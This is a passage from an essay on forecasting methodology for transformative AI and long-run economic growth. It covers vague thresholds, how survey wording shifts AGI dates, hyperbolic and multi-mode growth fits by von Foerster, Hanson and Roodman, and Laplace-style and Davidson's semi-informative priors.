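A four-year doubling clearly comes first in the first row but not in the last. The middle row falls just short of a doubling, and ordinary growth of 3% a year in human output would be enough to complete it. AI output grows smoothly in all three rows, so a one-year doubling that came first would not prove that the technology itself had jumped.

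Christiano thought several things would slow the process, including the time it takes to build capital and the possibility that people and AI systems are worth more together than apart. Even so, he raised his probability from 30% to between 40% and 50% that the one-year doubling comes first, with most of it on worlds close to the boundary. When so much probability lies there, the future in which a claim narrowly passes would be almost the same as the one in which it narrowly fails, and a forecaster should treat the two results as similar evidence.

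### Vague thresholds

Some thresholds have no sharp edge. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. From the valley, hikers can see that the path goes into the cloud and comes out above it. As they climb, the haze thickens gradually, and they cannot agree on the step at which they enter the cloud. The idea of the cloud is still useful, because it leads them to rope themselves together for the stretch with poor visibility and to pack cameras for the view from above. It is most useful while they are planning in the valley and least useful at the edges of the cloud. Ord thinks AI may already have reached the edge, since an article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems qualify as AGI.

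Vagueness about when a threshold is crossed does little harm if the range of disputed dates is short compared with the forecaster's uncertainty. Suppose reasonable people could date the crossing anywhere from 2036 to 2039. Ord gives an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years for transformative AI, and a three-year range hardly matters on that scale. But the outcome of a bet on whether the threshold is crossed before 2038 would depend on which date people accepted. The range would also matter when comparing two forecasters whose medians are two years apart.

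The more serious kind of vagueness comes from using one name for several thresholds. Ord is interested in the point at which AI brings civilisation-scale changes. He offers three examples: AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A commenter on the essay objected that these differ a great deal, and that people might argue for years over whether the first had been reached. If the rate of technological progress doubled in 2035 but most people still had jobs in 2060, a forecast of "transformative AI by 2040" would be right by the third threshold and wrong by the second.

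Ord accepts that his examples could occur at different times, but says he knows of no precise definition that would help him estimate the deadline for work on AI safety. One precise alternative is the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. That date might depend on a few remaining jobs that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons unrelated to the deadline. Ord would then need another forecast to get from that date to the deadline.

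A precise question can be the wrong one, but people can't learn from a forecast if they can't tell whether it came true. A forecaster with a vague threshold should therefore put a precise marker on each side of it. Hikers walking into a cloud, for example, could agree that they are not yet in it while they can see 100 metres, and that they are certainly in it once they can see less than 10. For AI, one marker might be the first year in which world output grows by 6%, and the other the end of the first four-year period in which it doubles. Forecasting a date for each marker also forecasts how long people could disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed.

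### How wording moves the date

Rewording even a precise definition can produce very different dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others the same about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

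In all three surveys of the series, the forecasts for occupations were much later than those for tasks. They should have been about as early, or earlier, because occupations consist largely of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 figure for occupations as 122 years from the survey.

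| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Journalists paid a lot of attention to the forecast's fall from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, but the gap between the two wordings in 2023 was five times as large. For the dates respondents gave a 10% chance, the gap was only ten years, with 2027 for every task and 2037 for every occupation.

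Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so some people who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars and other disasters. The occupations group had also just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or answered about adoption despite being told not to.

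The dates also depended on the form of the answer. The researchers gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. For the question about tasks, the first group's 50% point was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight, and the 2047 date depends partly on that choice.

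These dates are now outdated because AI has changed a great deal since 2023. The effect of wording is still a problem, partly because definitions change as people repeat them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap as a warning about framing, but describes the question about tasks as being about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, so a reader who relied on the review would attach the 2047 date to the wrong milestone.

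A forecaster can apply the same check to herself by wording her question in two ways that should give the same date, then answering both. If her answers are thirty years apart, a ten-year interval around either one is too narrow.

### Dividing up the end states

Forecasters who can't say where a transition will end can still list the possible endings and give each a probability. The endings have to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that every future falls under exactly one and the probabilities add up to 100%.

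Bostrom's four families of futures (extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity) do not meet this standard without extra rules. A civilisation could collapse three times, become posthuman and then die out, which would fit three of the families. Every species eventually dies out, so the list also needs a time horizon, and Bostrom suggests a hundred thousand years when he discusses extinction. Definitions borrowed from summaries can create further overlaps. *Long-term future*, a forum encyclopedia entry on his scheme, describes a plateau as a level beyond which no further advance is feasible. A posthuman society that had invented everything possible would fit that description. In Bostrom's version, technology levels off before it fundamentally alters the human condition, so that society would not count as a plateau.

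The next table classifies a society at the end of the horizon by the first rule that fits, reading from the top. The order of the rules is a choice, and with this order a society that became posthuman and later died out counts as extinct. The probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Class | Rule | Probability | Probability if the conjecture is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humans have died out and left no successors | 20% | 21.3% |
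| Posthumanity | Basic features of life have changed radically; for example, most people live past 500 | 55% | 58.5% |
| Recurrent collapse | World civilisation has collapsed and rebuilt at least twice | 5% | 5.3% |
| Plateau | An advanced civilisation exists, without radical change | 15% | 9.6% |
| None of these | For example, survivors of one collapse never rebuilt | 5% | 5.3% |

Bostrom gives reasons to think some classes are less likely than others. Endless collapse would need a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that saw it coming, yet too weak to kill everyone. Difficulty would cause a plateau only if people couldn't break the problem into manageable steps, because a long series of such steps would only cause delay. The last row has a low probability because he finds it hard to imagine a collapse that people survive but can never recover from.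 The table includes it because the list would not be exhaustive otherwise.

The last column shows that knowing the direction changes the forecast of the end state only a little. Suppose 6 of the 15 percentage points for a plateau belong to futures in which research goes on indefinitely but some important capability stays out of reach. The other 9 belong to futures in which people stop doing research, or have the capabilities and don't use them. Bostrom's conjecture excludes only the 6 points. It is compatible with extinction and collapse because both interrupt research. A forecaster who became certain of the conjecture would remove those 6 points and rescale the rest, raising her probability of posthumanity from 55% to 58.5%.

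An observed direction may rule out even less. Bostrom points out that history could run in cycles, with long periods of steady development followed by decay. Someone living in a period of development would see the same upward trend whether or not decay was going to follow.

### Signs that a claim can no longer fail

One sign that a claim can't fail is that its threshold moves after the evidence comes in. Definitions sometimes need to change because a milestone turns out to measure the wrong thing. The forecaster should then keep the old claim open until its horizon, record the result, and start the new claim separately. The doubling test could tempt people to skip these steps. In his reply, Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending mainly on how one values AI research. He raised this before the outcome was known,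 which is the right time, because if nobody chooses a measure before the event, both sides will be able to pick one afterwards that proves them right.

Another sign that a claim can't fail is that every outcome would count as a success. Roodman's "directional" reading of his model allows for both explosion and implosion. This is a fair summary of how the model behaves, but without a time limit it would be very hard to refute as a forecast. A testable version might be that, in at least one decade before 2076, world output will either grow by more than 6% a year on average or shrink. Fifty years of growth near 3% would refute it.

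If a forecaster doesn't state what would count against her forecast, readers may decide for themselves. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI transforming the world within a few years. Ord notes that many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction, though its authors meant it as an illustration. He expects some people to call it discredited if 2027 passes without such a transformation. But Kokotajlo's published forecast gives only about a 10% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive by 2027. That leaves about a 90% chance that such AI won't arrive by then, so the absence of such AI would be very weak evidence against him.

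## Fitting growth curves to long-run history

A claim with a variable, a threshold and a horizon can be proved wrong, but the forecaster still has to choose the horizon. One common method is to choose a formula, adjust its constants until the curve passes close to the historical estimates, and extend the curve to find the date when it reaches the threshold. The data determine the constants but not the formula, and several formulas can fit the same history well yet give very different forecasts for the next fifty years.

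### The doomsday equation

Biologists in 1960 often described a growing population with the logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off as crowding makes food scarcer and predators more successful. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes follow it reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate. A population that cooperates closely enough is like a single player in a game against nature, and extra members may make that player stronger. So they let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

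growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

If the constant k is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. Solving the equation gives the population in terms of the time left before it becomes infinite:

N = K / (time left)^k

They fitted this curve to 24 published estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958, after dropping any that seemed only to repeat another. The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and a final date of 2026.87 ± 5.50 years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. A margin of five and a half years is too wide to identify a day, though the decimal does fall in mid-November. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

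Because k is so close to 1, halving the time left roughly doubles the population. The curve gives 1.9 billion people with 100 years left and 3.7 billion with 50 left. The exact formula for the doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/k)) × time left, or 0.503 × time left when k is 0.990. Von Foerster and colleagues print 0.445, which looks like a slip because it would need a k of about 1.18. In 1960, with 67 years left, the formula implied that the population would double in about 34 years, but it took 40.

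The next table compares the curve with population estimates from Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper on his model of world output. The growth columns give the average yearly rate over the decade before each date.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Estimate (billions) | Growth on the curve | Growth in the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
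| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.6 (2019) | 9.3% | 1.2% |

For July 2026 the curve gives about 480 billion people, against the UN's estimate of 8.3 billion.

For the first thirty years, though, the real population was higher than the doomsday curve predicted. SciTechDaily (2026) reports that it began to fall below the forecast around 1993, which agrees with the table. Until then the equation predicted population better than most demographers did, and textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography often cited it uncritically. A chemical-industry witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary.

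The problem appears earlier in the growth columns. In the 1980s, estimated population growth was already well below the growth the curve predicted, while total population was still above the curve. A total adds up many years of growth, so it can stay close to a forecast long after the underlying process has changed. Anyone testing a growth curve should compare growth rates as well as totals.

### What the margin of error measured

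The margin of 5.5 years measured how far the final date could move while the same formula still fitted the estimates, and did not allow for the formula itself being wrong. For example, a child who is 86 cm tall at two and 146 cm at twelve has grown an average of 6 cm a year. A straight line may fit her heights closely, with a small margin of error on its slope, but it would predict a height of more than three metres at forty.

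As further grounds for confidence, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the formula and the population figures of his time, could have predicted the final date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This shows that earlier data lie near the same curve, but not whether growth departs from it after the data end.

Their other reason was that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. That figure is correct in years, but most of the population doublings on their curve came after the data ended. The curve has fewer than five doublings between the year 1 and 1958, and more than six between 1958 and the start of 2026.

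The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the paper in an essay that *Science* published in October 2026. According to Nautilus, he considers the mathematics sound and thinks the mistake was to treat the demographic conditions of one period as permanent. He imagines that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated from the trends that followed the start of farming would have expected the population to reach its present size by the year 1000.

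Some fits would have been even less accurate. Roodman's table has 50 million people in 1000 BCE and 150 million in 200 BCE. The simplest hyperbola through those two points reaches infinity in about 200 CE, but the table has 190 million people in both 200 CE and 500 CE.

Birchenall ends with a mock prediction. Japan's population is shrinking by 0.77% a year, and he calculates that if the world's population shrank at the same rate, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. As with von Foerster's date, the precision comes from the formula. A constant 0.77% decline from today's population would leave about two million people on that date, and an exponential decline never reaches zero, so his calculation must include some further assumption.

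Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted the curve using data up to 2023. He plotted 1 divided by the population, which turns a simple hyperbola into a straight line falling to zero. From about 1800 to 2000, the points follow a line that would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it. Before about 1700 he needed a separate, much slower curve, and he attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. So the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to two thousand years of data mainly describes the last three hundred.

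Yakovenko then replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. His new formula is symmetrical around the date when the old one became infinite, so it has to peak then, regardless of birth rates. The UN's estimate for July 2026 is already slightly above his peak, although he used World Bank figures, which are a little lower. The UN's medium projection puts the peak in 2084.

### Growth in separate jumps

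A forecaster could instead treat history as a few periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted such periods, which he calls modes, to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. The modes overlap, and he first models output as their sum.

A sum of exponentials can speed up suddenly without any outside cause. Suppose an old economy of size 1,000 grows at 1% a year and a new one of size 1 grows at 5%. After a century, the two together are growing at only about 1.2% a year. The new economy overtakes the old one after 173 years, and by year 250 the combined growth rate is 4.8%. A historian with rough data would see a long period of steady growth followed by a revolution, even though both economies grew at constant rates.

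Hanson's first version has four terms, with doubling times of 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. He had no natural interpretation for the 58-year term, which seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry, so he tried three terms and a more flexible way to combine them. Two modes of size x and y produce (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, the result is their sum. A larger a makes the transition sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. The best fit has a sharp transition from hunting to farming (a = 2.4) and a slow one from farming to industry (a = 0.094). Its doubling times are 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry.

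To say anything about the next mode, he had to assume it would resemble earlier ones. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next jump is similar, the doubling time will shrink from 6.3 years to a week or two. To estimate the date, he assumed that a mode lasts until it has multiplied output by about as much as some earlier mode did. He included the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting.

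| Curve fitted to the same output data | Average error | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 10% | Infinite output in 2004 |
| Sum of four exponentials | 1.8% | A jump in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, to a doubling time between 18 days and 4 years |
| Three exponentials with adjustable transitions | 1.7% | A jump in 1976, 1996 or 2072, to a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks |

The exponential versions fit far better, partly because they have eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola like von Foerster's has three. Growth on a hyperbola is always speeding up a little, so a slow decade is evidence against it, but on Hanson's exponential curves growth can stay steady for decades and then change within a few years. In his illustration, a new mode first affects growth noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 output has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. If growth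 changed that abruptly, the first one-year doubling of output would start before a four-year doubling was complete. This would contradict Christiano's "slow takeoff" prediction, which a simple hyperbola implies.

These forecasts rest on two or three earlier jumps, and three of the seven dates in the table had already passed when Hanson wrote. His preferred version gives 2067, 2075 or 2120 under a different assumption about how long modes last. His estimate of the jump's size also changed as he revised his work. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message announcing an early version, he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he described it as "measured in days, not years" and called the evidence weak.

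Hanson tested his curves by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it had industry becoming dominant in 2060 instead of 2020. But it estimated industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concluded that such curves estimate growth rates more reliably than dates.

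The constants in Hanson's preferred version of the model imply that output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but on Roodman's figures it only doubled. Less than half of this gap arises because Hanson's data count improvements in the quality and variety of goods as extra growth. So far, growth has not moved towards the 6.3-year doubling time.

### Roodman's equation

Roodman returned to a single law but added chance to it. In his equation, Y is GWP and dY is its change over a very short time, dt:

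dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is growth from reinvested output, the second is a constant rate of decay (δ is negative in Roodman's fits), and the third is a random shock. In the shock term, dW is a tiny step in a random walk and σ sets the size of the shocks. Dividing the equation by Y gives a growth rate of sY^B + δ, plus the shock. The constant B, which Roodman calls the scale effect, determines how strongly growth responds to the level of output. If s is zero, growth is exponential on average. If B is 1, doubling output doubles the reinvestment part of the growth rate.

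His preferred fit has B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 47%, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. The curve accelerates less sharply than von Foerster's but still reaches infinity at a finite date.

Shocks matter more in this model than in an ordinary curve with errors added afterwards. A plague in an early century makes the economy smaller, which lowers its growth rate and delays everything that follows. This is why the twenty histories he simulated diverged by thousands of years. To fit the equation, he chooses the constants that make the sequence of historical estimates most probable, calculating the probability of each estimate from the one before it. The calculation is manageable because 1/Y^B, which reaches zero when output becomes infinite, follows an equation that economists already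 use for interest rates.

He tried four versions of the data. Two start a million years ago and two in 10,000 BCE. Annual figures are available from 1950 on, and he used either all of them or about one per decade.

| Data start | Figures since 1950 | Scale effect B | Median explosion year | Chance of no explosion, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Yearly | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |
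| 1 million BCE | Each decade | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | Yearly | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE (preferred) | Each decade | 0.55 | 2047 | Almost 0 |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version. He suspects that language changed how technology accumulates, so earlier data may follow different rules. He also thinks yearly figures include short-term recoveries and slumps that hide the long-run tendency. These are reasonable grounds, but another careful analyst could have chosen the third row and reported 2073.

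The last column depends even more on the data. With the longest record, the model implies that humanity's economic takeoff was very unlikely. Dropping that record's three oldest figures makes the takeoff almost certain. From 2019, all four versions make an explosion practically inevitable. The fits therefore give opposite answers about whether the modern economy was bound to emerge, even though they roughly agree about this century.

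The predicted date also depends on which variable is fitted. When Roodman fitted the equation to population instead of output, the median explosion year was 2175. For output per person it was 2028, but that fit is poor because the typical simulated history starting in 10,000 BCE explodes before 6000 BCE.

### Growth since 1960

The preferred constants also give an expected growth rate for an economy of any size. The next table uses Roodman's output figures to compare the expected rate at the start of each period with average growth over that period.

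| Period | Expected growth at the start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The economy grew much faster than the equation predicted in the late nineteenth century and for some time after the Second World War. Since then, predicted growth has almost tripled while actual growth has fallen. By 2019 the equation implied growth of about 7% a year, which would double output again by about 2027 if there were no further shocks. At the pace of 2010 to 2019, output would not double until about 2039.

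Roodman checks the fit by finding where each observation falls in the distribution the model predicted for it. If the model were right, these positions would be scattered at random between the bottom and the top. Instead they climb steadily for 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall steadily from 1960 onwards. A statistical test rejects the hypothesis that successive positions are independent. In the abstract of another version, Roodman gives the nineteenth-century surge a p-value of about 0.1. A departure that large would occur about one time in ten if the model were correct, so on its own it is weak evidence against the model.

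The misses look larger when he predicts each observation from a model fitted only to earlier ones, as a forecaster at the time would have had to do. A model fitted later includes the surge in its data, so its constants already reflect it.

Recent steady growth also pushes the forecast later. When Roodman ended his preferred series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding data up to 2019, which lacked the expected acceleration, moved it to 2047. The standard error of eight years does not reflect this sensitivity because, like von Foerster's margin, it leaves out model error.

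### How much rests on ancient estimates

A long-run growth curve needs figures for periods when nobody counted people or measured output. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) considers six datasets on past world population and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work". The datasets rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, but according to Roodman, later authors copied or adjusted earlier figures, so the six together may provide little more information than one.

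Estimates of ancient output are weaker still. Of the 36 figures in Roodman's preferred series, 21 are for dates before 1500. Only two of these, for the years 1 and 1000, use a direct estimate of world income per person. He sets income per person at a subsistence level of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and fills in the rest by assuming that it rose and fell with population. As he points out, this makes income per person fall between 1300 and 1400, when historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became better off. The assumption also builds a link between population and income per person into the data, which is part of what the model is supposed to detect.

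Roodman responds by changing the old figures and fitting the model again. He takes a published scale of uncertainty, which runs from ±100% in 10,000 BCE to ±75% in the year 1 and ±1% in 2000, and shifts every figure down or up accordingly. The oldest figures change by a factor of 2.7. Lowering all the figures moves the median explosion year from 2047 to 2050, and raising them moves it to 2043. Using a different series for ancient income moves the median year from 2031 to 2022 when both series stop in 2000.

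These tests shift all the ancient figures in the same direction, which keeps the curve smooth, so they show only that a consistent bias would hardly affect the date. Suppose the estimate for 3000 BCE is twice the true value and the estimate for 1000 BCE is half the true value. Correcting both would leave the average level about the same but turn gradual growth into a sudden rise. Historians could easily make errors like this, since they usually fill gaps in the data by assuming steady change.

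Estimates of ancient population are good enough to show that growth sped up enormously, but not whether it did so smoothly. On Roodman's figures, population grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, the rate is still between 0.03% and 0.05%, compared with an average of 1.6% from 1950 to 2019.

### One law or several revolutions

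If farming and industry each raised growth for separate reasons, a single curve fitted through both is not an especially reliable guide to what happens next. Much of the evidence suggests breaks in the growth trend. Yakovenko found that the yearly increase in population roughly quadrupled around 1693, and Naudé (2026), using a different method in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700.

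In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) argues that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital, normally grows by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. An addition of 1 is 2% growth at a productivity level of 50 but only 1% at a level of 100. In his account of the distant past, the yearly addition hardly changed except at breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930, when it increased. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, report strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, and find that professional forecasts are consistent with it.

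On this view, the percentage growth of productivity declines slowly until another break raises the amount added each year. Nobody can date the next break from the size of the economy. But the finding doesn't directly contradict a fit to GWP, because GWP also reflects population and capital.

Roodman argues that a complete break between past and present is an extra assumption, and that a simpler account should come first. When both output and years before 2050 are plotted on logarithmic scales, twelve thousand years of output lie close to one line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as "gentle undulations". But these scales compress early history. The 5,000 years after 10,000 BCE take up less of the graph than the three decades from 1990 to 2020, so a break that lasted several centuries in ancient times would be almost invisible.

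A better reply draws on Hanson's suggestion that the number of chances to discover a faster way of growing could be proportional to the size of the economy. Revolutions would then come closer together as the economy grew, and over a long enough period a series of them would look like a hyperbola. In that case both sides could be right about the past, but they would still disagree about the present. Someone who believes in one smooth law has to explain why growth has been below the curve for about forty years, while someone who believes in jumps can treat those years as an ordinary interval between jumps.

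The record since about 1980 favours jumps over a smooth law, or at least over this one, but it doesn't show that another jump is coming. Two revolutions are too few to estimate the usual time between them, and the data would look the same whether or not there will be another.

### Reading a forecast of infinity

Roodman takes the infinity in his forecast as a sign that the equation omits something that stops being negligible as growth speeds up, and he names three candidates. Real investment happens in steps and takes time to spread, so growth of 1% an hour can't work like growth of 1% a year. People would also change how much they save and consume if the economy began to transform. Finally, production depends on a limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

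Only the last clearly puts a ceiling on output, and the ceiling may be very far above today's level. The limits rule out infinite output, but the collapse in his simulation with depletable resources suggests that they don't make a smooth levelling-off more likely.

Roodman also argues from theory that steady growth is unstable. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and many economists expect something similar to continue. Combined with slower population growth, that implies world economic growth of 2.5% a year or less. But standard models produce steady growth by assuming that some input, such as technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. When Roodman lets every input depend on output, steady growth is unstable for plausible parameter values. Steady population growth might have explained steady economic growth, but US population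 growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

This argument weakens the case for treating steady growth as the natural state of an economy, but it doesn't show that steady growth is about to end. Two centuries of stable growth in a leading economy are evidence even if nobody can explain them, and so is the fall in births. The long record also contains two accelerations that almost nobody foresaw, and a forecaster who looked only at data since 1950 would have no reason to expect a third. She should therefore give more probability to growth well above or below the recent range than those data suggest. How much more is a matter of judgment, because the dates from the fitted curves move by decades when the formula, the variable or the last year of data changes.

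## Setting a starting estimate for timing when evidence is thin

Fitting a curve requires a record of something that has been growing. For many transitions, a forecaster has no such record and knows only that people have tried for some number of years and failed. She can turn that into a rough prior on timing, but the prior depends on how hard she thought the task was beforehand, when she starts counting, and what she counts.

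### Laplace's rule and Davidson's correction

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance, p, of rising each day, and that before any observations every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Each year of effort that hasn't produced the technology counts as a failed trial. If every trial has the same chance of success, p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, weighted equally, this is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 failures is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that next year fails too, (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of success next year is therefore 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 72 after 70 years of failure.

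Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this rule to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. When he counted from 1956, the year AI research is usually said to have begun, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He rejected the calculation because someone using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%.

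Both problems come from treating every value of p as equally likely, when ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose the first-year probability, which can be written as 1/(b + 1). In its simplest form the prior density of p is b(1 − p)^(b − 1), and Laplace's rule is the case where b is 1. Averaging over p as before gives a chance of b/(b + n) that n years pass without success. If n years have already passed, the chance of getting through m more is (b + n)/(b + n + m), so:

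chance of success in the next m years = m/(b + n + m)

The constant b works like b imaginary failures added to the real ones. It is also the median wait, measured from the start, because the chance of success within the first b years is b/(b + b), or one half. The table applies the formula to AGI at the start of 2026, after 70 years of waiting and with 74 years left until 2100.

| First-year probability | b | Chance within 74 years, judged at the start | Chance within 74 years, after 70 years without success |
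|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 99% | 51% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 43% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 20% | 17% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 7% | 6% |

Seventy years of failure roughly halve Laplace's figure but barely change the last row, because someone who expected the work to take a thousand years learns little from the first seventy. A forecaster who gives AGI a very low probability must therefore be relying mostly on an initial assumption that the task is extremely hard, rather than on the long record of failure.

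As m grows, the formula approaches 100%, so a forecaster has to add any probability of "never" separately. If she uses a first-year probability of 1/300 and reserves 10% for "never" at the start, then after 70 years without success she should assign about 12% to "never" and 15% to success by 2100.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's report, objects that research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Research isn't literally a series of random yearly trials, but Davidson argues that the formula doesn't need real trials, because a forecaster can treat it directly as a distribution over the total time required, with median b and a long tail. This is a reasonable defence of the formula's shape, but it doesn't help anyone choose b.

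### Where the first-year probability comes from

To choose b, Davidson looked for reference classes, meaning sets of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. He used four.

| Reference class | First-year probability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | The examples are successes |
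| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Relies on a guess about how many will arrive |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Only two past cases |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Proving a theorem is not much like building AGI |

He thought the mathematical conjectures had the best data but were the least relevant. He considered all his arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and said others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

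The bias in the first row could be large. Davidson's eleven successes took a median of 75 years. Suppose that for every field that succeeded there was another, like alchemy, that never did. Then only a quarter of all fields would have succeeded within 75 years. Matching that would require a b of 225 instead of 75, which cuts the first-year probability from 1/76 to 1/226. A forecaster should therefore list the projects people were attempting at some past date before checking which ones worked.

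The forecaster also has to decide how quickly failure should lower her estimate. Davidson's full formula controls this with another constant, the number of "virtual successes", which the simple version sets to 1. If the first-year probability is 1/100, fifty years of failure lower the yearly chance to 1/150 when the constant is 1, to 1/600 when it is 0.1, and only to 1/105 when it is 10. Davidson found the drop to 1/600 too large for AGI and the drop to 1/105 too small. A high value makes sense only when many close precedents have already shown how hard the task is.

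In March 2021, Davidson asked what chance of AGI someone should estimate if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and since then had heard only how much effort and computing power AI research was using, and that AGI hadn't arrived. His estimates therefore deliberately leave out everything AI systems could do. With one trial per calendar year, his central estimate was a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. After he averaged over other ways of counting trials and put 10% on AGI being impossible, it was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2036 were 1% and 18%. These results now matter mainly as an example of the method.

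### Gott's rule and the Lindy effect

If b is much smaller than the time already waited, the formula simplifies to m/(n + m). The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same result in a different way. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. He therefore gave the wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

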